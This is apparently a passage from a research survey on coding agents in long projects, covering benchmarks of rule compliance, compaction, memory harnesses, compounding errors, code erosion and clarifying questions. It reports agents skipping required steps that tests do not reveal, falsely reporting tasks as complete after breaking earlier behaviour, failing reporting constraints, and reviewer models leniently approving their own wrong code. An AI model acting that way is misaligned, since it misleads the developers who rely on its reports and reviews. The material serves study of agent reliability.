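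Developers also set rules for how an agent should work, for example that it must reproduce a bug before fixing it. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests such rules together with limits on the code itself. It adds 2,836 constraints, modelled on what developers ask for in practice, to 358 tasks from 23 real projects, or about eight per task. It checks both the finished code and the log of the agent's actions.

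Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline did best of the 19 combinations. It met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every requirement on only 19.0% of tasks. Anthropic has since released stronger models. GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode had the next-highest share of tasks with every requirement met, at 12.3%. Compliance also depended on the harness. GPT-5.3-Codex completed almost the same share of tasks in Cline as in OpenCode, but met every requirement on only 9.2%.

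Agents followed some kinds of constraint much more reliably than others. The figures below are averages over seven models in both harnesses.

| Kind of constraint | Share met |
|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | 72.4% |
| Security and dangerous operations | 68.7% |
| Limits on what to change | 66.6% |
| Testing | 56.6% |
| Use of tools | 55.7% |
| Order of work | 50.1% |
| Reporting | 41.0% |

Many of the constraints near the top are prohibitions, which an agent can satisfy by doing nothing, while those near the bottom require it to act at the right moment and then describe accurately what it did. The top two rows are based on only 49 constraints each, so their exact order means little.

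The drop from 70.1% to 19.0% doesn't by itself show that adding constraints makes each one harder to meet, because independent failures would produce an even larger drop. An agent that met each of eight constraints independently 70% of the time would meet all eight on only about 6% of tasks (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on some tasks.

The scoring for whole tasks is also harsh. Some tasks deliberately include two conflicting constraints and say which one takes priority. An agent that correctly sacrifices the less important one still fails the task. Five engineers reviewed constraints from 50 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible, so even a flawless agent would score below 100%. The judging model agreed with the engineers less on questions about the order of steps than on other questions.

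In Constraint Decay, agents mostly followed the structural rules, but their programs worked less well. In ANCHOR, agents broke many of the constraints but solved the underlying tasks about as often with them as without them, with a mean change of +0.7 points over 14 combinations. An agent can't skip the database if the service has to store its data there, but it can skip reproducing a bug and still deliver a working fix. A user who looks only at the test results won't notice the skipped step.

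A direct test of whether constraints compete would give an agent one constraint alone and then the same constraint among ten others. Until someone runs that test, the claim that rules in a long list crowd each other out is plausible but less well supported than these figures suggest. The section on written specifications covers whether more detailed specifications help overall.

### Invariants the agent never finds

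An invariant that nobody wrote down may still be visible in the code, like the one-customer rule in the billing program. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested whether agents discover such rules. The test used three generated Python programs of 27 to 30 files, each with 15 or 16 planted rules, such as a ban on one module importing another directly. Every rule left some evidence in a test, the documentation or the structure of the code. An agent could take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching, and after every third action it had to write down the connections and rules it had found so far.

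Sapunov scored the agents' reports of the rules using F1, which is 1 if an agent reports all the planted rules and no false ones, and falls with every omission or false report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.78, GPT-5.3-Codex 0.74, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.52 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.13. All of these models now have successors.

The agents opened only about half of the files. To test whether this explained what they missed, Sapunov gave two models all the files at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.52 to 0.70, so its choice of files had held it back. GPT-5.3-Codex improved only from 0.74 to 0.76 and still missed about as many rules, so opening more files would not have been enough.

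These scores probably overstate how well agents do in ordinary work, because the prompt told them to look for rules and gave an example of each type. With an earlier prompt that explained less, every model scored zero. A developer who asks an agent to add refunds doesn't also ask it to list the rules the code must follow, and an agent that can name a rule may still break it while writing code.

Agents in the test also left out things they had already found. Gemini 2.5 Pro had listed correct connections between modules by its ninth action, then dropped 12 of them from its next report. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, never dropped a correct connection. Sapunov suggests that some models rewrite the report from scratch each time instead of updating it. If so, the model may still have had the information but not written it down. The results are preliminary, with one run per model on each program.

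Dente and colleagues removed features from 20 working versions of their publishing service and asked agents to rebuild them, without describing the structure of the surrounding code. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands passed everything on 55% of the tasks, and no other pairing of model and agent framework did better. The result shows that agents often fail when they must infer conventions from code, but size may also explain some failures, because some features were large, with up to 2,604 lines to replace.

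### What compaction removes

Compaction is the most familiar explanation for lost requirements, and it happens often on long projects. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long sessions from volunteers who used Claude Code or Codex, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user messages. Of these sessions, 42 had been compacted at least once, with 169 compactions in total.

*CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of compaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One was the usual summary. The other, introduced in the paper, shortens or deletes old material without rewording it. It keeps the task description and the latest exchanges in full, cuts the agent's older reasoning to short excerpts, and removes long tool outputs, which the agent can fetch again. At each new compaction, it also discards what it kept from the previous one, so it never condenses the same material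 twice.

The table shows the share of tasks that Kimi K2.6 solved. The limits are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Method | No compaction | 32,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 59.2% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 43.0% |
| Shortening without rewording | 59.2% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 50.0% |

At the 32,000-token limit, the loss from summaries is smaller than the variation between runs. It becomes serious only at 8,000 tokens, much less than coding agents normally have. Claude Code with GLM 5.3 Flash had a 71.0% success rate using its built-in summaries when sessions peaked at around 45,000 tokens, compared with 73.0% in the default setup with a 200,000-token window, a difference that is also within the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues' method reached 76.7%.

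Nguyen and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to a problem with repeated summarizing. Each summary condenses an earlier one, so omissions accumulate, and a mostly complete summary gives the agent no apparent reason to reread the original files. This would explain the results, but the experiment compares only success rates, and deleting stale material might also help for other reasons.

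These tasks are also a weak test of whether requirements get lost, because the user states the whole task in the first message, which the new method always preserves. On a real project, a user might add an important rule in the fortieth message. Nguyen and colleagues say their method discards all direct information after two compactions, so the rule might then survive only through its effect on the agent's later work. A method that does well on these tasks could therefore do badly on a project where the user keeps adding requirements.

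Ding and colleagues studied whether models kept the manner of a neutral assistant during long sessions. Deep into a coding session, for example, a model was more likely to name a favourite programming language than to say it had no preferences. The change often appeared early, and compaction didn't reliably reverse or worsen it. These findings concern tone and don't show whether compaction preserves what the user asked for.

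Compaction clearly can remove a requirement, and a tight enough limit makes agents fail more often. It is still unknown how many requirements are lost this way in normal use. Tang and colleagues' data can't answer that question because most of their sessions were too short to need compaction.

### Keeping a record outside the conversation

The harness can store requirements outside the conversation and bring them back when the agent needs them. Yan and colleagues built ProjectGuard to do this. After each exchange, it uses a model to extract the user's decisions and saves them in small text files, revising the old entry if the user has changed the design. It also keeps an inventory of the program's files and functions, so the agent can find and reuse what it has already built. Before the next request, ProjectGuard writes a short brief with the relevant decisions and the modules to preserve.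 When the context window is nearly full, it starts a new session with a summary of the whole record.

In Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised the average content score under gradual disclosure from 2.718 to 3.000. The score with the full paper was 3.031, so ProjectGuard recovered 90% of the loss. The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181 out of 371, and severe failures fell from 72 to 49.

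The 90% figure covers only content. ProjectGuard recovered more than all of the lost content on some papers and made others worse. For the combined score, which includes reuse, the median recovery in Claude Code works out at about 34%. These percentages vary widely when the original loss was small, but they suggest that a typical project would recover less than 90% of its loss.

Codex lost almost no content, so ProjectGuard had little to recover, and on average across the papers it made content slightly worse relative to the gap. But reuse improved on 15 of the 19 papers with a usable figure, even though the Codex sessions went through an average of 23 more compactions with ProjectGuard than without it. Frequent compaction therefore doesn't have to ruin a project if the agent gets the important facts back afterwards.

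*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records mainly what the agent has learned and done. The agent notes its current problem and theory, its findings and decisions, the parts of the program that depend on each other, and the work that remains. The harness condenses these notes into a brief. Before certain risky edits, such as a change to how other code calls a function, it searches for callers, tests and documentation that the edit may affect. If the agent keeps rereading the same file or shows other signs of being stuck, a separate session searches the full record for clues the agent has overlooked.

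Zou and colleagues compared Claude Code with and without StateHarness, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both cases. They tested both setups on sequences of code reorganisations (RefactorBench), five long terminal tasks (LHTB) and 37 series of related bugs (ChainSWE).

| Measure | Claude Code alone | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: complete sequences finished | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: checks on related code and documentation | 87.0% | 95.4% |
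| LHTB: mean score | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: leftover inconsistencies | 60 | 43 |
| ChainSWE: regressions | 16 | 23 |

The improvement in related code and documentation matters most for drift because users rarely mention these parts. It came from import statements and documentation, but the places where code calls a changed function got no better. The rise in regressions shows that an agent with better notes can fix more bugs and still break more working code. StateHarness also used about 42% more tokens and 28% more time on the bug series.

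LongHorizon-Harness, a more elaborate system with separate managing, working and auditing roles, did worse on that test than Claude Code alone. It fixed 32.5% of the bugs, caused 47 regressions and took more than seven times as long. Keeping track of a project outside the conversation is evidently not enough by itself.

It is also uncertain how much of StateHarness's gain comes from the record, since the system adds searches, reminders and checks too. In one example, Claude Code made too broad a change to shared code both with and without StateHarness. Without it, the agent ran the tests for the bug and stopped when they passed, leaving ten regressions. With it, the agent also followed an instruction to rerun tests for the files it had changed, found a failure and narrowed the fix. The extra test run may have mattered more than the record.

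Sapunov's experiment isolates the effect of written notes more cleanly, by letting some agents see their earlier reports while they explored and having others write only a final one. GPT-5.3-Codex got better at finding both connections and rules when it could see its earlier reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash got much better at finding rules, from 0.27 to 0.52, but no better at finding connections. Notes can therefore help without extra tests or searches, but the benefit depends on the model.

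An agent can also record a problem without trying to fix it. In one of the terminal tasks, the agent had to reproduce a research paper's compression results. It measured 56.67 bits per value against a target of 57.50, recorded the mismatch, noted that further calibration might be needed, and finished without trying again.

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter record, in which every requirement has a status such as active, replaced or cancelled and the agent plans only from the active ones. They haven't tested it. Such a list would help with rules that the user stated and later changed, but it would help with the billing program's one-customer rule only if a developer wrote the rule down or the agent worked it out from the existing queries.

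## How unnoticed mistakes spread into later work

Suppose the developer accepts the refund feature and a week later asks for a monthly revenue report. In a new session, the agent reads the refund code to see how the program stores refunds. It finds decimal amounts, has no reason to suspect a mistake, and writes a report that treats the stored amounts as dollars. The report is correct, but the original mistake is now harder to fix. Anyone who changes the refund table to whole cents will make the report count a $19.99 refund as $1,999.

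*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how far unnoticed mistakes spread by giving agents long series of requests and letting them build on their own earlier work, whether or not it was correct.

### Twenty requests in a row

Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each chain reproduces a stretch of a project's real development. Language models wrote the requests from the tests the developers had added at the time, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then compared each request with its tests until all three accepted the wording. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' original changes passed every test in it.

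Each request starts a new conversation, in which the agent works on the code left from the previous request. When the agent submits its work, hidden tests check the code against the new request and all the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows even if the work is wrong. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, attempted every chain eight times in mini-swe-agent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Four of the models also ran on a subset of 58 chains in Codex CLI and two other harnesses, and none completed more chains than in mini-swe-agent.

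| What counts as success | Average | Range over models |
|---|---|---|
| One request, starting from the developers' code | about 95% | 93–97% |
| One request inside a chain | about 74% | 66–84% |
| A whole chain, judged by the final program | 51% | 39–67% |
| A whole chain with no slip at any point | just under 40% | 28–56% |

Most of the drop from 95% to 74% comes from the scoring, not from agents getting worse at individual requests once they work on their own code. Inside a chain, a request counts as failed while any test from an earlier request still fails. If an agent makes a mistake in request 3 and nobody repairs it, requests 3 to 20 all count as failures, even if the agent does the last 17 perfectly. Agents introduced a new failure in 8.6% of requests, and another 18.3% failed only because of an older mistake.

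The 95% also comes from a favourable sample. Cuadron and Gupta measured it only at points where the agent, with retries, had got its own earlier code right, so the sample probably leaves out some of the hardest parts of the work.

### How small failure rates add up

While a chain is still free of errors, an agent fails on roughly 3–6% of requests. If failures are independent, the chances of success multiply, as with the forty rules in the refund example. At a failure rate of 3%, 54% of chains should get through all 20 requests without an error (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). At 6%, 29% should (0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29). The observed range is 28–56%. When Cuadron and Gupta did this calculation with each model's own failure rate, it overestimated the first-attempt scores by no more than 2.9 points.

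Compounding therefore explains almost all of the strict score. A chain fails on this score at its first mistake, so the effect of that mistake on later steps can't lower the score further.

Judging only the final program gives a higher score because an agent can repair a mistake before the chain ends. In the first attempts, 1,697 of 2,800 chains broke at some point, but 360 of those passed every test after request 20. These repairs account for the gap of 10 to 15 points between the two scores.

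Most mistakes, however, remain. Depending on the model, only 14–33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those that did usually passed within one or two requests. An agent that doesn't know about a mistake has little reason to look for it, and is less likely to come across it by chance once it has moved on to other parts of the program.

Some of the recorded mistakes may not be the agents' fault. Cuadron and Gupta had models examine all 4,787 new failures in the first attempts. In 795 of them, about one in six, a reviewing model concluded that the hidden test was stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. These labels are only a rough guide, since two models given the same failures chose the same label just 55% of the time. But a single unfair test is enough to make a chain fail, so the true completion rates are probably somewhat higher than reported.

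### What the next request builds on

An agent could fail later requests because its earlier code is badly organised or because it is wrong. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same kind of next request with three kinds of starting code: the developers' code, the agent's own code that had passed every hidden test, and the agent's own code with an unnoticed mistake.

Agents did almost as well on their own verified code as on the developers' code. Across eleven models, they ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better on their own code, and averaged one point worse. The difference stayed small even after agents had written the code for 14 requests, although the margins of error there are wide.

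An unnoticed mistake made much more difference. The table shows how often the code for the next request failed that request's new tests, so the old mistake isn't counted twice.

| Model | After a verified request | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
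| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because agents tend to make mistakes in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is often difficult too. This difficulty accounts for a good part of the rise for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The remaining differences are 9, 15 and 19 points, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

The comparison also wasn't fully controlled. The runs after a mistake continued an existing conversation, while those on the developers' code started a new one, and two of the models ran with different settings. The effect was also large, at 14 to 26 points, when the next request didn't touch the code behind the mistake, which is surprising if agents fail because they use faulty code directly. Still, building on broken code probably raises the failure rate, since all three models failed more often when they did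 so.

A chain of requests for cleo, a Python library for writing command-line programs, shows how such a mistake arises. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function. Two of them, used alone, had to register the function as a command. The agent, GPT-5.6, built this correctly. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work together on one function and didn't mention using one alone. In a new conversation, the agent looked through the project's history for behaviour to preserve. The decorators came from the latest commit, which was the agent's own work on request 8. Seeing that they were so recent, it concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote them. The decorators then worked together, the visible tests passed, and the agent reported that the work was complete, but the decorators no longer worked alone and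 stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

Request 9 didn't repeat the behaviour asked for in request 8, but five of the ten models still handled request 9 correctly on the first attempt, so the mistake was avoidable. A user who had already asked for the behaviour would have seen no need to ask again.

Regressions like this are common. Of the first failures in each chain, 44% broke something that had worked before, and 85% of those broke part of an earlier request. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its tests but older behaviour broke, so a user who tried only the new feature would have accepted the work.

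BOBA-Bench hides the tests for finished features, so it resembles a project in which nobody adds tests after accepting a feature. This makes it harder than many real projects, where developers usually keep those tests and the next agent can run them. When Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier tests visible, the success rate on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data, whether the models were working on their own code or the developers'.

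### Agents as judges of finished work

A second agent could review each change before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 1,090 wrong implementations from the chains, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run tests, but on average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

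The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models accepted fewer, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. They were less strict with their own work, accepting 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, catching 23% of the wrong implementations while rejecting 8% of the correct ones.

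These figures don't show that an agent's opinion of code is worthless in general. The agent that wrote each wrong implementation in the test had already judged it acceptable, so the obvious mistakes were gone. Some implementations may also have been marked wrong because of an unfair test. But the mistakes that get past the first agent are the ones a reviewer would need to catch. The section on checking against a specification covers other ways of auditing work.

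### What one message from outside changes

A user can often see that something is wrong without knowing why. To imitate such a user, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and that it should fix the repository. They sent this message after any request, except the last, that left a chain test failing. The agent then had one round of repair, in a fresh conversation, before the next request.

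The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 percentage points, though for three of the ten the gain could be due to chance. The share of newly failing tests that passed again after the next request was 8–30% without the message and 28–60% with it.

The repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the fresh conversation, in which the agent has to work out how the code fits together before it can fix it. The extra rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, a substantial increase given that a typical agent uses a few hundred on an ordinary chain.

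In a related experiment, the agent stayed in the conversation where it had made the mistake. Five models repaired 29–45% of their mistakes in one round. The next request failed 3–12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as on verified code, and 23–31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. The mistakes that agents could repair may have been in easier parts of the projects, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help.

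Giving the models more information worked better than giving them more attempts. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 each repaired about 30% of their mistakes after the bare message, but about 46% when it also named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message took roughly three rounds to match that. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the mistakes remained.

Occasional false alarms did little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that one in ten correct submissions had failed, completion fell by at most two points, and agents nearly always left the correct work intact. When the false alarms rose to one in two, most of the benefit disappeared. A user who suspects a problem therefore does little harm by saying so.

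The messages in this experiment came from hidden tests that covered every request in the chain, but a real user has to notice the problem first. In the refund example, the user would have to open the refund page with more than one customer in the database. This check is worth doing before asking for the revenue report, because the report will depend on what the refund code does.

### Code that works but gets harder to change

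In BOBA-Bench, verified agent code was nearly as good a base for later work as human code, but the chains started from programs that people had written. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start with an empty folder and have to build on their own design. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent receives a new description of what the program must do and extends its earlier code in a fresh conversation. The descriptions don't specify the program's internal structure, so the agent has to choose it.

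In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files, and later stages add other languages and more complex searches. An agent that assumes Python throughout the program has to rewrite much of it later.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two ways in which code deteriorates. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. It starts from a weight for each function:

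weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of all functions' total weight that comes from functions with more than 10 such paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, those ten also weigh 200 in total, so erosion is 0.5.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options. Across 15 models, agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-run Python projects.

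Erosion also grew about five times as fast per stage in agent code as per sampled commit in the human projects. That comparison is loose, because a stage adds a whole feature to a young program, while a commit may be a small change to a mature one. Stronger evidence of a difference is that only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

No agent solved all the stages of any problem. GPT-5.5, the best model tested but no longer OpenAI's newest, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. The pass rate for the main features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per stage more than doubled. The deteriorating code may explain part of the decline, but later stages may also be harder, and agents carried forward functional mistakes as well as poor structure.

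Orlanski and colleagues tested different prompts on three GPT models, which gives some indication of how much the structure matters. One prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, and another required a plan before any code.

| Model and prompt | Stages fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, habits to avoid | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
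| GPT-5.3-Codex, plan first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, habits to avoid | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4, plan first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, habits to avoid | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5, plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts produced much cleaner code, but as the program grew, the code generally still deteriorated at about the same rate as without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of habits ended with better code than it started with. The prompts raised the cost by an average of 12.1% and didn't increase the number of stages passed. Correctness appeared to drop, but this may be partly because the results without the prompts come from each model's best run.

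Cleaner code did not lead to more correct programs, which suggests that poor structure was not the main reason for failure. This fits the finding that agents can build almost as well on their own verified code as on human code. But both experiments cover at most 20 steps, and poor structure could matter more over several years of changes. It also makes the code harder for people to review from the start.

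### Where a long task first goes wrong

Mistakes can also spread within a single task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs from software repair, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Annotators marked the first decision in each run that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led it away from a solution. Models then sorted these mistakes by type.

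Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, were the most visible mistakes and made up 45% of the total, but about two-thirds of them followed from something the agent had got wrong earlier. The first mistake was most often one of reasoning or planning (46%). In the refund example, the first mistake is the agent's assumption that decimals are acceptable, which it makes well before any calculation goes wrong.

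In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. This doesn't show that each mistake causes the next, because a difficult problem will produce several mistakes in a row anyway. Rahman and colleagues didn't run a test like the one in which agents attempted the same requests on the developers' code.

Software agents still often recovered. Their reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Agents doing terminal tasks usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test or an error message reveals the mistake, and a passing test confirms the correction. The researchers describe these results as directional, and the two groups did very different tasks, so feedback may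 not be the whole explanation.

The high recovery rate is compatible with BOBA-Bench, where most mistakes remained to the end, because the two studies measure mistakes at different points. During a task, an agent can correct anything that produces an error it can see. In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, so most of the remaining mistakes were ones the visible feedback hadn't exposed. The agent gets no new feedback about them from the next request unless that request uses the same code.

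Finding the mistake afterwards is also hard. Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete records of failed runs, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs. All six now have successors. A much smaller model that the team trained for this purpose did better. When it chose between several attempts at the same task, success on a standard set of software repairs rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. This modest gain requires the agent to do the work several times.

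### Whether long tasks are harder than the sum of their parts

Agents complete fewer long tasks than short ones, but that alone doesn't show that length makes the work harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose comparing the result for a long task with a prediction from its separate parts. If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, one would expect it to complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If it actually completes all four only 10% of the time, something other than compounding must account for the difference. They call the logarithm of the ratio the horizon residual:

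horizon residual = ln(expected success ÷ observed success)

In the example, it is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.41. A value of zero means that the parts fully predict the result. A positive value means that the agent did worse than predicted, but it doesn't show why. A long conversation, earlier mistakes or a larger program may have made the later parts harder.

BOBA-Bench reports scores of 95% on single requests and 51% on whole chains. Twenty independent requests at 95% each would all succeed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), slightly less than the strict score of just under 40%. By this rough calculation, the residual is about −0.1, so there is no extra difficulty to explain.

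The calculation is too crude to be conclusive, because chains differ greatly in difficulty. Of the 280 chains, 46 were completed by all ten models on the first attempt and 44 by none. If agents had a 99% success rate per request in half the chains and 91% in the other half, the average would still be 95%, but they would complete about 48% of chains without a mistake. Correcting for the selective sample behind the 95% would lower that share. A proper test would require a separate prediction for each chain.

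Another result suggests that length adds some difficulty. In chains that were still free of errors, the average failure rate across the ten models rose from 3.7% in the first five requests to 5.3% in the last five. One would expect it to fall, because chains that stay error-free that long are probably easier than average. Later requests have more existing behaviour to break, although they may also be harder in themselves.

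Stronger evidence comes from ChainSWE, the series of related bugs that Zou and colleagues used to test StateHarness. Peng and colleagues report that agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. Both are success rates per bug, so the drop can't be explained by requiring agents to fix every bug in a series. Nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. In BOBA-Bench, agents do almost as well on their own verified code as on human code, so uncorrected mistakes are a more likely cause of the drop than the agents' programming style. The correct starting code may also have helped by showing how the developers solved earlier problems.

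Starting a new conversation for each request may itself make the work harder. In Cuadron and Gupta's earlier BOBA-Bench runs, which used one conversation for a whole chain, Claude Fable 5 got every request right in 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% when each request started a new conversation. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 52.1% and 36.1%. The settings and scoring differed, and Cuadron and Gupta warn that the results aren't interchangeable. Still, an agent that remembered request 8 would have been less likely to conclude that nobody depended on cleo's new labels. Users therefore have reason to continue a session while it fits in the context window, or to give a new session a record of earlier decisions.

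Compounding and inherited mistakes also call for different remedies. Anything that makes a slip less likely, such as a clearer request, has a benefit that compounds over the whole project. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 2.5% per request would raise the share of 20-request chains without a slip from 36% to 60% (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60). Checking the work between requests gives the agent a chance to repair a slip before the next feature depends on it, though it doesn't prevent the slip.

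## Asking clarifying questions before and during the work

One question about how the billing program stores money would have kept decimal amounts out of the refund table and the revenue report built on it. But if an agent asked about every open choice, the user might finish sooner without the agent. Agents fail at each step of asking well: noticing that something is missing, judging whether the gap matters, asking something the user can answer, and using the answer.

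### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule is to ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of rework > cost of interrupting the user

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that answering a question takes the developer five minutes, including the time to get back to other work. Decimal amounts have a 30% chance of being wrong, and changing the format later would take two hours. The expected rework is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. A guess about the label on the refund button might have a 50% chance of being wrong, but fixing it would take only two minutes. The expected rework is one minute, so the agent should guess.

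Reading the code first can often make a question unnecessary. If the agent finds that every existing amount is in whole cents and uses whole cents too, the chance of a wrong guess might fall to 2% and the expected rework to 2.4 minutes, which no longer justifies a question. The agent should still ask if a mistake would stay hidden until other features depended on it. If fixing it then took ten hours, the same 2% chance would mean 12 minutes of expected rework.

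The rule assumes that the user knows the answer. If the chance of this is only 50%, the expected saving is halved. The rule also assumes that the agent can estimate its chance of being wrong. In the refund example, the agent never considered that the new query might need to be restricted to one customer. It effectively put the chance of a mistake at zero, so it would not have asked however much rework a mistake could cause.

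### How much asking recovers

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured what agents gain from asking clarifying questions. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had judged these issues complete enough to solve. GPT-4o then shortened each issue, keeping the general problem but leaving out the details needed to fix it.

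Agents then worked from the full issue, the shortened issue alone, or the shortened issue with a simulated user who could answer questions. GPT-4o played this user and had the full issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change. If a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't have the information.

The prompt required agents to ask questions, because otherwise they rarely did. All six models solved significantly more issues when they asked questions than when they didn't, up to 74% more, but significantly fewer than when they were given the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The sixth model was Qwen 3 Coder, and all six are now several generations old.

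A second experiment tested whether the models noticed when an issue lacked details. Each agent received either a full or a shortened issue and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger prompt said that its success depended on having every relevant detail.

| Model | Neutral: failed to ask when needed | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask when needed | Strong: asked needlessly |
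|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the stronger prompt. Llama began asking about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. These gaps should also have been unusually easy to notice, because the shortened issues had fewer error messages and less code than vague issues written by real people usually do. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed an agent that noticed the gap later.

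Vijayvargiya and colleagues judged the questions by how much information the agent gained from the answers. They converted the agent's information before and after the answers into numerical vectors and measured the distance between them. Qwen gained the most (0.179) but asked six questions on average, while Sonnet 4 gained almost as much (0.171) with four. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Llama gained the least (0.101) and asked vague questions, such as whether anyone knew a workaround.

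Some agents also used the answers poorly. When the simulated user told Qwen which files to change, Qwen often searched the code for them anyway.

### Do newer models ask better?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on gaps that are harder to see. People removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts exploring. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore, but 11% when it had only the task description.

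The table shows the results for the software tasks. An agent passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

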